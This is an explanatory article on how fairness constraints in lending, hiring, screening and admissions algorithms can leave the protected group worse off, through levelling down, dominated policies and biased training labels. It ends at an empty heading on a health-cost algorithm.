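# When fairness constraints on algorithms harm the group they are meant to protect

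## What fairness constraints demand and what counts as harm

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, extra medical care or a benefit. Such a model learns from past cases and scores each new person, and the decision follows from the score. The results often differ between groups that discrimination law protects, such as those defined by race or sex. A fairness constraint requires the decision rule to satisfy a condition of equality between groups, either exactly or within a tolerance.

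There are many fairness conditions, and they conflict. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, it had rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The tool's developers answered that people rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) recounts that both sides wanted equality between groups but were comparing different statistics.

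Fairness constraints are usually meant to help the disadvantaged group, which is the group with the lower rate of favourable decisions, or the worse predictions, before the constraint applies. Several studies report that a constraint can leave this group worse off than having no constraint. Some studies observed the harm, while others simulated it or derived it from a mathematical model, and their definitions of harm vary.

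### From a score to a decision

A lender can use a model to give each applicant a score that rises with the estimated chance of repayment, then approve everyone who scores above a threshold. The best threshold for the lender depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, calculated it for a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed that the lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of avoiding default. A bad loan then costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a missed good one, and the most profitable single threshold is the score at which 82% of people do not default.

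When groups' scores are distributed differently, applying one threshold to everybody gives the groups different selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, and it is usually lower for a group with lower scores. Better data will not necessarily close the gap. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the average true risk in a group equals the group's overall rate of the outcome. Two groups that default at different rates must therefore have different risk distributions, whatever facts about the applicants the model uses.

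The selection rate takes no account of whether the lender approved the right people. Three other rates do:

- The true positive rate is the share of qualified people who are selected (in lending, the share of those who would repay who get a loan).
- The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people who are selected.
- Precision is the share of the people selected who turn out to be qualified.

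### The constraints

In the formulas below, $\hat{Y}=1$ means the decision is favourable, $Y=1$ means the person is actually qualified, and $A$ is the person's group, 0 or 1.

| Constraint | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal selection rates | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$ |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=1)$ |
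| Equal false positive rates | Unqualified people are selected at the same rate in each group | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=1)$ |
| Equalised odds | Equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates | Both of the two formulas above |
| Unawareness | People who differ only in group membership get the same decision | $d(x) = d(x')$ whenever $x$ and $x'$ agree on every feature except the group |

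Exact equality is rare in practice. *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) lets the two groups' rates differ by at most a chosen number $\delta$, where $\delta = 0$ means exact equality. A looser version of demographic parity, which Hardt and colleagues connect with the "80% rule" in legal writing, requires the lower selection rate to be at least four-fifths of the higher one.

Unlike the other constraints, unawareness restricts the inputs to a decision rather than its results. Hardt and colleagues call it ineffective as a guarantee of fairness because other features often reveal the group anyway. Still, the law often requires something like it. Yang and colleagues cite the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the United States, which bars lending decisions that depend explicitly on race or gender. A rule is group-aware if it may use group membership to make decisions and group-blind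 if it may not. Engineers can train a group-blind rule to satisfy demographic parity or any of the other equalities, so a lender may have to satisfy both unawareness and a second constraint.

Engineers can impose a constraint before training by altering the data so that the features no longer carry information about the group. They can also add the constraint to the objective that the model optimises during training, or keep the trained model's scores and change how they turn into decisions. Hardt and colleagues proposed this last approach. For equal opportunity, their method sets one threshold per group so that the true positive rates match. Equalised odds is harder because two rates have to match at once. It generally takes two thresholds in a group, with approval above the upper one, refusal below the lower one and a weighted coin flip in between.

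The choice of stage may matter less than it seems. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proves that the best available trade-offs between the decision maker's interest and a single measure of fairness come from group-specific thresholds. A training procedure that aims for those trade-offs will tend to produce such thresholds implicitly. The proof does not extend to constraints that equalise two rates at once, such as equalised odds.

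### A lender with two groups

Suppose a lender receives applications from two groups of 100 people each. In the first group 50 people would repay a loan, and in the second 80 would. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the lender's score ranks everyone who would repay above everyone who would not. With no fairness constraint, the lender cautiously approves only the top 40 people in the first group and the top 70 in the second, so every approved borrower repays. The selection rates are 40% and 70%, the true positive rates are 80% (40 of 50) and 87.5% (70 of 80), and precision is 100% in both groups.

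The first group is the disadvantaged one. Demographic parity requires the lender to close the 30-point gap between the two groups' approval rates, but the lender can set the shared rate at any level.

| Approvals (first / second group) | Change for the first group | Change for the second group | Defaults in the first group | Precision in the first group | True positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
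| 40 / 70 (no constraint) | – | – | 0 | 100% | 80% / 87.5% |
| 70 / 70 | +30 | 0 | 20 | 71% | 100% / 87.5% |
| 55 / 55 | +15 | −15 | 5 | 91% | 100% / 69% |
| 40 / 40 | 0 | −30 | 0 | 100% | 80% / 50% |
| 20 / 20 | −20 | −50 | 0 | 100% | 40% / 25% |

The defaults in the table are minimums. Only 50 people in the first group can repay, so 70 approvals in that group must lead to at least 20 defaults. A lender whose score predicts repayment imperfectly would see more.

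All four parity policies satisfy the constraint exactly. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) point out in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that a classifier meets demographic parity if it gives favourable decisions to the same share of each group, whether that share is everyone, no one or anything in between. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates but doesn't set their level either. In the example, the lender could satisfy it by approving 50 applicants in the first group and 80 in the second, in which case everyone who would repay gets a loan and both groups gain. It could also approve 40 and 64, a true positive rate of 80% in each group, but then the second group would lose six loans and the first would gain none.

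Something other than the constraint must therefore determine the level, usually the decision maker's own objective. Moving from 55/55 to 70/70 adds 15 repaid loans in the second group and 15 defaults in the first. If a default costs 4.6 times what a good loan earns, the move loses money, so a lender free to choose will not make it. On the 2003 credit scores, Hardt and colleagues calculated that a single threshold for all races would keep 99.3% of the greatest possible profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. The lender bears these losses, which do not in themselves harm either group but do give the lender a reason to look for the cheapest way to comply.

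### Three kinds of harm

The most obvious harm is losing favourable decisions. At 20/20, the first group loses 20 loans that its members would have repaid, and the second group loses 50. The selection rate is enough to detect this loss if it is reported separately for each group. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that researchers tend to report only the difference between the groups, which is zero in all four parity policies.

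Predictions can also get worse while the number of favourable decisions stays the same. Suppose the lender settles on 40/40 but has little data on the first group and picks its 40 borrowers there at random. About 20 of them will repay and 20 will default. The selection rate is unchanged, so demographic parity still holds, but the group's true positive rate has fallen from 80% to 40% and its precision from 100% to 50%. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, consider this one of the main defects of demographic parity, and note that it can arise without ill will when training data for one group are scarce.

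Equalised odds rules out that failure, but it can make predictions worse in another way. Every group must have the same pair of error rates, so if the score separates good borrowers from bad ones less well in one group, the lender is limited to error rates achievable for that group and has to decide less accurately about everyone else. In the credit-score calculation, this also made lending more cautious, so people in every group who would have repaid were slightly less likely to get a loan than under equal opportunity.

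The last kind of harm is easy to miss because it looks like a benefit when only approvals are counted. At 70/70 the first group gains 30 approvals, but 20 of those 30 people default. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a borrower who defaults faces fees, penalties and more expensive or scarcer credit later on. Yang and colleagues add that more recorded defaults can harm the whole group by making its members look riskier to the next lender. Precision is the statistic to check for this harm. How far the problem extends beyond lending depends on how much a favourable decision harms someone who turns out to be unqualified. In cancer screening, an unnecessary scan is a much smaller harm than a missed tumour, so lower precision may be acceptable in exchange for a higher true positive rate.

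### Worse off than what, and which group

To say that a constraint harmed a group is to compare two states of affairs. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, separate two comparisons that ordinary speech runs together. They give each score $x$ an expected change $\Delta(x)$ in the well-being of a person who is selected at that score (in their lending example, the change in the person's credit score). The average change for group $j$ is then

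$$\Delta\mu_j = \sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,\Delta(x),$$

where $\pi_j(x)$ is the share of the group with score $x$ and $\tau_j(x)$ is the probability that the institution selects them. A policy causes active harm if $\Delta\mu_j$ is below zero, so that the group ends worse off than before the decisions. It causes relative harm if $\Delta\mu_j$ is lower than it would have been under the unconstrained rule.

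In the example, let a repaid loan improve a borrower's position by one unit and a default worsen it by $c$ units. With no constraint, the first group gains 40 units in total. At 70/70 it gains $50 - 20c$. If $c = 2$, the total is 10, which is relative harm but not active harm. If $c = 3$, the total is −10, which is active harm, because the group would have been better off with no loans at all. At 55/55 the total is $50 - 5c$, so the group gains more than it does without the constraint as long as $c$ is below 2. At 20/20 the total is 20 for any $c$, which is relative harm but not active harm.

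That last result depends on Liu and colleagues' assumption that a refusal has an average effect of zero, which is reasonable for a credit score but much less so for a patient turned away from treatment. Relative harm also has a weakness, because it is measured against what the institution would have done without the constraint, which may not have been good. Even without the constraint, the lender in the example was refusing ten people in each group who would have repaid.

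It also matters which group bears the loss. At 40/40 the second group loses 30 loans and the first still has 40. This is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making one or more groups worse off without making another better off, but it does not harm the group that the constraint was meant to protect. The 55/55 policy is harder to classify. It makes 110 loans, as the unconstrained lender did. If the lender has money for only 110, the first group can gain 15 loans only if the second loses 15. If the lender has money to spare, it could have approved the extra 15 people in the first group without refusing anyone in the second.

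Which group counts as "disadvantaged" can depend on the constraint. Yang and colleagues use the label for the group with the lower value of whichever rate the constraint equalises. Under equal false positive rates, that is the group whose unqualified members are approved less often. It is odd to call this a disadvantage where a bad loan hurts the borrower.

### Three explanations

Researchers who accept that constraints sometimes hurt the disadvantaged group disagree about the cause. Some attribute the harm to the criteria. A rule that measures only the gap between groups can be satisfied by a loss to one group as well as by a gain to the other, which raises the old philosophical objection to levelling down. Others attribute the harm to the data and methods, and argue that mismeasured outcomes, unrepresentative samples and careless training do damage that a better-built system could avoid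 under the same constraint. Still others attribute it to incentives, because the firm that has to comply also chooses how many people to approve and how much to spend on predicting well, and those choices determine who is made worse off to achieve equality.

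## The view that the equality criteria themselves cause the harm

A condition such as demographic parity requires groups to be equal but does not specify at what level, so another criterion is needed to set it. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that in machine learning this criterion is nearly always accuracy or a similar measure. Researchers rank fairness methods by how accurate a model remains at a given degree of equality, and developers then choose the most accurate model that meets the condition. Mittelstadt and colleagues think this way of choosing causes the harm, so fixing bugs in the software would not help.

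### Why the most accurate equal model takes from both groups

Reversing a classifier's decision about a person with a 95% chance of being qualified will probably introduce a mistake, while reversing its decision about someone with a 51% chance barely lowers accuracy on average. An engineer who has to close a gap between two groups while keeping as much accuracy as possible will therefore change the decisions in the least certain cases, which usually occur in both groups.

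Suppose a model approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified, and it approves 20 fewer people in the disadvantaged group than in another group of the same size. Near the cut-off, each group has one person at every percentage point. Approving the person at 49% lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.02, because approval would be right 49% of the time and refusal 51%. The engineer could close the gap by approving 20 more people in the disadvantaged group, down to someone with a 30% chance, which would lower the expected number of correct decisions by 4.2. The reduction would be only 2.0 if the engineer closed the gap by approving ten more people in that group and refusing ten in the other.

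The same reasoning gives a general rule if the scores are calibrated, meaning that 60% of the people who score 60% turn out to be qualified, whichever group they belong to. Let the engineer lower the cut-off by $a$ in the disadvantaged group, which has $n_D$ members, and raise it by $b$ in the advantaged group, which has $n_A$. At the new cut-offs, changing one more decision costs $2a$ or $2b$ correct decisions and moves the group's selection rate by $1/n_D$ or $1/n_A$. The total loss is smallest when closing a little more of the gap costs the same in either group:

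$$2a\,n_D = 2b\,n_A.$$

If $a$ is above zero, so is $b$. The most accurate solution takes something from the advantaged group as long as that group has members near the cut-off. If the disadvantaged group is a tenth the size of the other, its cut-off moves ten times as far.

Only methods that adjust thresholds after training do this openly. But Mittelstadt and colleagues cite work by Michael Lohaus and others that found a range of methods for enforcing demographic parity made statistically indistinguishable decisions about individuals.

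On this account the disadvantaged group still gains. In the example it gets 10 more approvals, compared with the 20 it would get if the engineer closed the gap entirely by raising that group's approval rate. This gain depends on the developer measuring the groups' rates on data that the model has not trained on, and on the model being able to identify, or at least infer, who belongs to which group. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that if either condition fails, nothing guarantees a gain for anyone. They cite tests of image classifiers in which most methods lowered the average true positive rate of every group.

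### Cancer screening and two toolkit runs

Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the argument with an imaginary system that predicts who will develop lung cancer. It has a lower true positive rate for Black patients than for white patients, so it misses a larger share of their future cancers. To put numbers on the example, suppose 100 Black and 100 white patients will develop the disease, and the system flags 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the white patients.

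The developers first move the Black patients the system is least certain about from low risk to high risk. The system now flags 70 of the 100. It also sends more healthy Black patients for scans, which is justified at first. Eventually there are too many false alarms to justify going further, and a gap of ten points remains. The developers can still close it by reclassifying uncertain white patients as low risk until the system flags only 70 white patients as well. This leaves ten more white patients without follow-up and does not help any Black patients.

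The example is persuasive because diagnosing one patient does not prevent another from being diagnosed. If the hospital could scan only a fixed number of people, refusing scans to some white patients would free places for Black patients, who might then benefit. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that a health authority may have such a limit. They add that a model usually has no information about how much of a resource is available, so it cannot determine whether a loss to one group would help another.

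They also looked for the pattern in two free software toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. For Fairlearn they used the example in the quick-start guide, which trains a decision tree on the Adult data, a set of American census records that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They made the tree deeper, ten levels instead of four, so that it could treat men and women differently. Then they ran the code three times, with a different constraint each time:

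| Rate that the constraint equalised | Group whose rate rose | Group whose rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Women | Men |
| True positive rate | Women | Men |
| True negative rate (unqualified people refused) | Men | Women |

The lower true negative rate for women in the last row means that more women who earn less than $50,000 receive the favourable prediction. Whether this loss of accuracy hurts them depends on what happens to people whom a system wrongly approves.

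From the AI Fairness 360 toolkit, Mittelstadt and colleagues chose a method that gives some training cases more weight than others. Some of the toolkit's other code samples failed to improve fairness even on their training data. With the chosen method, women's results again improved and men's got worse. The data was German Credit, a set of loan applicant records, according to the paper's text, but Adult according to the chart's caption.

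Neither toolkit's results show that equality criteria hurt the group they are meant to protect. Women did better than under the unconstrained model, except in the ambiguous case of true negative rates. The runs support the charge of levelling down only if men's losses did nothing to produce women's gains. Mittelstadt and colleagues leave that question open when reporting the runs but answer it with a later experiment on the Adult data. In that experiment, a minimum rate constraint (a floor for every group in place of equality between groups) raised women's selection rate to men's without lowering men's, but with a greater loss of accuracy. All these results come from benchmark data, not from actual decisions about loans or jobs.

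### Policies that are worse on every count

A separate argument does apply to the disadvantaged group. In the 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three co-authors argue that popular fairness criteria typically lead to Pareto-dominated policies, meaning that another policy is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

Corbett-Davies and Goel and their co-authors begin with diabetes screening, where patients do not compete for tests and each patient experiences both the inconvenience and the benefit. They used survey data on about 15,000 American adults to estimate each person's risk from age, body mass index and race. Under a recommended rule of screening anyone with at least a 1.5% risk, 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans should have the test. A health service could satisfy demographic parity by raising the threshold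 to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans, which would screen 75% of each group.

About six in every hundred Asian Americans would then miss a recommended test, and six in every hundred white Americans would be tested against the recommendation. Neither group would benefit, because the difference in selection rates was serving both well. White Americans are the disadvantaged group if disadvantage means a lower selection rate, but the people who would lose useful care are Asian Americans, who have a higher rate of diabetes (11% against 9%).

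In general, a group's selection rate or error rate reflects everyone in the group, including people far above or below the threshold, but patients' welfare depends on whether the threshold is in the right place. The rates can therefore differ between groups even when the threshold is right for everyone. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Corbett-Davies, Goel and their co-authors prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the policy that is best for patients violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. "Almost every" is a technical phrase here. Exceptions exist, but they require such an exact balance between the distributions that a small change in either one would destroy it.

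College admissions are harder because places are limited and people disagree about the goals. Corbett-Davies and Goel and their co-authors simulated a million applicants for a college that can admit a quarter of them. Applicants in one group, the target group, have had fewer educational opportunities, so on average they are less prepared and score lower on the admissions test. Everyone on the admissions committee wants a well-prepared class and more students from the target group, but they disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. An earlier treatment of the example, by Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, writes the value of admitting an applicant with features $x$ as

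$$u(x) = P(\text{graduates if admitted} \mid x) + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{applicant is in the target group}],$$

where the last term equals $\lambda$ for members of the target group and zero for everyone else. Committee members can disagree about $\lambda$ as long as none of them puts it below zero. The policies that nobody can improve on one goal without giving up some of the other form the Pareto frontier.

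The simulation tested five causal criteria, which refer to what would happen if the college made a different decision or an applicant belonged to another group.

| Criterion | What it requires of the college |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual equalised odds | Equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not |
| Principal fairness | Equal admission rates across groups among applicants with the same prospects both if admitted and if rejected (a rejected applicant may graduate elsewhere) |
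| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, the same share in each group would have graduated if admitted |
| Counterfactual fairness | Applicants would have had the same chance of admission if their race, and everything it affects, had been different |
| Path-specific fairness | The same, but counting only some effects of race (here, its effect on test scores through educational opportunity) |

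Every policy that satisfied any of the five equality criteria fell below the frontier, meaning the college could have admitted both a better-prepared class and more of the target group.

The last two criteria were the most restrictive, because they left the college with only a lottery. Counterfactual fairness requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the people that applicant might have been in the other group. For the applicant with the highest chance, none of those people can have a higher one, so they must all have the same chance as the applicant. If a change of race could have led to any test score, those people include everyone in the other group. Every remaining applicant must then match that group's average, so the whole pool has the same chance of admission, regardless of preparation.

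For the less extreme criteria, the proof is a counting argument. Any policy on the frontier sets one threshold per group, so a college with two groups has two numbers to choose. The limit on places removes one of these choices, and requiring a single equality between the groups removes the other. Counterfactual equalised odds requires two equalities, so a policy on the frontier would satisfy both only by coincidence. The same is true of ordinary equalised odds.

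The theorem does not cover demographic parity or equal false positive rates, because each imposes only one equality. Corbett-Davies and Goel and their co-authors say that policies satisfying either can sometimes lie on the frontier. Equal opportunity is also a single equality, so the counting argument does not rule it out. These are among the criteria that developers use most. Counterfactual predictive parity also imposes only one equality, but a further proof shows that, under an assumption about the shape of the distributions, every policy satisfying it is dominated when the target group has a lower average graduation rate. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) reworks the admissions example and identifies another criterion that many policies on the frontier satisfy, so dominance depends on which criterion the college picks.

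A dominated policy does not necessarily cause relative harm either. A committee that cares only about academic preparation will admit few applicants from a group with lower scores. A lottery would admit both groups at the same rate and so give the target group more places. The lottery is still dominated, because a third policy would give the group at least as many places and produce a better-prepared class. But that third policy usually needs a separate threshold for each race, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. A target group that cannot have the better policy may still prefer the constrained one to what the college would otherwise do.

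*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) also finds that maximising welfare under a fairness constraint can harm both groups. It proposes that the decision maker first find the policies on the Pareto frontier, without the constraint, and then choose the fairest of them. This way, fairness still affects the outcome but cannot lead to a policy that is worse for everyone.

### How a stricter constraint can cost both groups

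Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, showed that tightening the tolerance on a fairness constraint can make the disadvantaged group worse off. They measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who receive the favourable label, and track how that share changes as the tolerance shrinks.

Their model is a linear support vector machine, which separates likely positives from likely negatives with a straight boundary in the space of features. Each person has features $x_i$ and a group label $z_i$ of 0 or 1, and $\bar z$ is the average label. The constraint is

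$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\bar z)(\theta^{\top}x_i+b)\right| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\theta^{\top}x_i+b$ measures how far a person lies from the boundary and on which side. The formula limits how strongly group membership can go together with a high score. It is a stand-in for equality of the decisions themselves, which is much harder to build into training.

As the tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks, the boundary moves and the model fits the data less well, but labels change only at particular values of $\epsilon$. Between those values, measured fairness improves but every decision stays the same. At some of the values where labels change, a person loses the favourable label and nobody gains one, either because an unqualified person is no longer approved or because a qualified person is now refused. That person's group is worse off, the other group is no better off and the decision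 maker has a less accurate model. Hu and Chen also prove that tightening the constraint can leave both groups and the decision maker worse off. On the Adult data, with men and women as the groups, each group's welfare rises and falls as the tolerance changes, and some stricter settings are Pareto-dominated by looser ones.

This result is the most direct support for the view that the criteria themselves cause the harm, because the proof does not depend on bad data or a careless developer. But Hu and Chen only compare a strict constraint with a somewhat looser one, and the disadvantaged group might do better under either than with no constraint. The stand-in formula may also be partly responsible for the harm, because a model can satisfy it more closely without narrowing the gap in actual decisions. Hu and Chen reply that similar formulas would produce the same kind of uneven path. They also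 measure welfare by counting favourable labels, so a loan that ends in default counts as a benefit, unlike in lending studies that follow borrowers after approval.

### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers were debating equality at a lower level long before fairness toolkits existed. Derek Parfit gave the best-known statement of the problem in his lecture *Equality or Priority?*. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be an improvement in at least one way, even if the better-off lose what they had and the worse-off gain nothing. Mittelstadt and colleagues, drawing on Parfit, give the example of a government that ends unequal access to public housing by abolishing public housing. Many people find it hard to see anything good in that. To answer Parfit's objection, those who value equality for its own sake would have to say what is good about it.

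Parfit offered an alternative, the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This view gives a strong reason to catch more of the cancers the system misses in Black patients, but no reason to miss more in white patients. The objection also does not apply to egalitarians who condemn an inequality because it arose from injustice, since they need not welcome every way of removing it. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly accept equality measures as a warning that a system may be treating a group badly, but they reject using those measures as the target when choosing a model. They call this practice "strict egalitarianism by default" because hardly anyone who follows it has chosen the philosophy behind it.

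Switching to a different theory of justice does not automatically solve the problem. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) considers a rule that requires the share of people who have enough to be equal across groups. Developers could satisfy it by lowering the share in every group. The paper adds that Mittelstadt and colleagues' call to "level up" leaves open what developers should raise, just as a call for equality leaves open what should be equal. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes keeping the equality rule but adding a baseline for each group, so that nobody can satisfy the rule by pushing the better-off group down. If that works, the defect in the usual criteria is the lack of a baseline, which developers can add without giving up on equality.

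### When equality could justify a loss

Larry Temkin, the philosopher who wrote *Inequality* (1993), defends egalitarians by attacking the objection's assumption that an outcome cannot be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. His counterexample is an afterlife in which sinners fare better than saints. Many people feel that something is wrong with this arrangement even if changing it would benefit nobody. If they are right, fairness can matter for reasons other than anyone's welfare, and equality might too.

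This defence is weaker than it may sound. Temkin is a pluralist, someone who values equality alongside other things such as welfare, and a pluralist can say that levelling down improves a situation in one respect but makes it worse overall. Whether an algorithm should level down then depends on how much people lose. Ten missed cancers are far too much harm to accept for equal true positive rates, but a slightly less relevant list of job adverts might be acceptable, at least if the inequality was undeserved.

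Relational egalitarians, such as Elizabeth Anderson, care less about how much each person has than about whether people can live together as equals, without servility or arrogance. On this view, some losses are worth bearing because they break down a hierarchy. Mittelstadt and colleagues recount how Benton County in Oregon, facing a lawsuit over marriage licences for same-sex couples, suspended marriage licences for everyone until the dispute over the state's marriage law was settled. Gay and lesbian residents saw the suspension as a temporary measure taken on their side.

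Under the same theory, other cases are also wrong. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black and white residents were then treated equally, since neither could use the pools, but the city had signaled to Black residents that it would rather have no pools than let them swim with white people. The Supreme Court upheld the closures in 1971. The two cases are formally alike, since each authority withdrew a benefit from everybody. Distinguishing them requires knowing why the authority acted and how the people affected understood it, which can't be determined from selection rates.

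For algorithms, the relational defence is most plausible where one group's advantage holds another back. If a hiring score unfairly favours men, women rank lower, and removing that advantage helps women even if their own scores stay the same. Because women gain, this is not levelling down in the strict sense, though men lose. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such losses when people compete for something scarce, but not for goods such as an accurate cancer diagnosis, which one patient can have without taking it from another.

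They also describe a use closer to what Benton County did. A developer whose model works well only for the advantaged group could deliberately hold back its performance for that group, so that the company has little to sell until the model works for everyone. The loss would be temporary and meant to secure a later gain for the disadvantaged group. Corbett-Davies, Goel and their co-authors similarly allow that a hospital might reasonably accept somewhat worse decisions from a race-blind rule if the rule earned patients' trust and led to better care in the long run.

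Each of these defences requires someone to know that a group is losing, say what the loss is supposed to achieve, and check that it achieves it. Mittelstadt and colleagues find that this rarely happens in fair machine learning. Researchers may justify their choice of fairness measure, but they seldom justify how a model is made to satisfy it.

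## The view that faulty data and methods cause the harm

Equal opportunity is a condition on how a model treats people who really are qualified, but engineers can enforce it only on the people in the training data, using what was recorded about them. If a biased manager marked good employees as failures, a model can satisfy the constraint in the training data while violating it in reality. The training procedure may also reduce accuracy more than the constraint requires. On this view, errors like these cause much of the harm that critics attribute to equality criteria, and engineers could correct them while keeping the same constraint.

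The view also implies that a constraint need not make decisions worse. A constrained model can't fit its training data better than the best unconstrained one, because the constraint only removes options. But when the data are wrong, the model that fits them best may not be the most accurate about people.

### How a constraint can correct wrong labels

A label is the outcome in the training data that a model learns to predict, such as whether an employee did well. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies what happens when the labels are right for an advantaged group but biased against a disadvantaged one.

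Suppose an employer has records on 800 people from the advantaged group and 200 from the disadvantaged group. Half of each group have strong CVs. In both groups, 80% of people with strong CVs and 20% of people with weak ones are qualified, so the most accurate rule is to hire everyone with a strong CV. But a biased manager marked half of the qualified people in the disadvantaged group as unqualified.

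| Group and CV | People | Qualified in fact | Qualified in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, strong | 400 | 320 | 320 |
| Advantaged, weak | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| Disadvantaged, strong | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Disadvantaged, weak | 100 | 20 | 10 |

Without a constraint, a model trained on these records will reject everyone in the disadvantaged group, including 100 qualified people, because even among those with strong CVs, most appear unqualified.

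Under equal opportunity, the model can reject everyone in the disadvantaged group only if it also rejects everyone in the advantaged group. Rejecting everyone would produce 450 apparent mistakes, and hiring everyone would produce 550. Hiring the people with strong CVs produces 230. It also satisfies the constraint, because the true positive rate in the records is 80% in both groups (320 of 400 and 40 of 50). Blum and Stangl prove that no other rule satisfying the constraint produces fewer apparent mistakes than the best of these three. The employer therefore gets the most accurate rule, and the disadvantaged group goes from no jobs to 100.

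This works because the manager was as likely to mislabel a qualified person with a strong CV as one with a weak CV. The people who still appear qualified are therefore a representative sample of all qualified people, so the true positive rate is measured correctly. However, the false positive rate is distorted. It appears to be 40% in the disadvantaged group and 20% in the other, so equalised odds would rule out the best rule.

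Blum and Stangl report that demographic parity can also fail, though it would succeed in this example because selection rates do not depend on labels. It fails when qualified people are missing from the data. Suppose half of each group is qualified, but half of the disadvantaged group's qualified members are never recorded. A perfect rule would then select a third of the people recorded from that group and half of those from the other, which violates parity.

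The general result allows for both problems. Let $r$ be the disadvantaged group's share of the population, $\eta$ the error rate of the best rule, and $\nu$ the chance that a qualified member of the group gets the wrong label. Let $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ be the chances that its qualified and unqualified members appear in the data at all. Equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_+(1-2\nu)-\eta\beta_-\big]>0,$$

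$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_--\eta\beta_+(1-2\nu)\big]>0.$$

The first inequality ensures that the best rule makes fewer apparent mistakes than rejecting everyone would, and the second ensures that it makes fewer than accepting everyone would. In the example, the two sums are 0.44 and 0.64. If the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of the population, both inequalities hold for any $\eta$ below a third, however severe the bias.

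A larger disadvantaged group can reverse the result. Swapping the group sizes, so that the disadvantaged group has 800 people and the other has 200, lowers the first sum to −0.04. Rejecting everyone now produces 300 apparent mistakes, against 320 for the best rule. Under the constraint, the employer hires nobody, whereas it would otherwise have hired 100 people from the advantaged group. Accurate labels would have prevented this levelling down.

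The theorem also assumes that both groups are equally qualified, that the best rule errs equally often in each, and that qualified people are mislabelled at random. The employer must have unlimited data and be able to tell the groups apart. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma 2023) extends the result to any distribution of the data, though the most accurate rule must still satisfy the constraint on the true data and meet a robustness condition.

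### Testing against the true labels

Most studies that find a trade-off between fairness and accuracy measure accuracy against the recorded labels. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, argue that this carries the bias in those labels into the test. Because true labels are rarely available, they simulated the problem by treating the reoffending records in the COMPAS data as correct and corrupting them at chosen rates. They then trained models, some with demographic parity as a goal, on the corrupted records.

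The fairer models often looked less accurate when scored against the corrupted labels, but they were more accurate than the ordinary model when scored against the original labels, and their lead grew as the corruption increased. The researchers had sampled the data for this test so that both groups had the same true rate of reoffending. When they kept the real difference between the groups, pursuing parity lowered accuracy when the labels were only slightly biased and raised it only once they were biased enough.

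A second experiment left out some of the protected group's positive cases from the training data. Two of the methods enforced parity on this distorted sample and overcorrected, selecting the protected group at a higher rate than the other on representative test data, which harmed the advantaged group. A third method enforced parity on a large set of representative unlabeled cases and stayed close to equal rates throughout. All three methods used the same constraint, so which group was harmed depended on the data used to check it.

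One of the methods that overcorrected was reweighing, which gives some training cases more influence than others. *How to be fair?* (2024) revisited the experiments and found that reweighing dealt with selection bias but not with label bias. In Blum and Stangl's model, reweighing can correct either bias alone but not both together. Suppose a group has 30 qualified and 90 unqualified members. If half of the qualified get the wrong label and two-thirds of the unqualified are missing from the records, the records show 15 qualified people out of 60. The share is still a quarter, so reweighing has nothing to correct despite the wrong labels.

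The evidence from *Unlocking Fairness* is suggestive rather than strong. Reviewers for the NeurIPS 2019 conference accepted the paper for its ideas but found its technical contribution and experiments lacking.

### The health-cost algorithm

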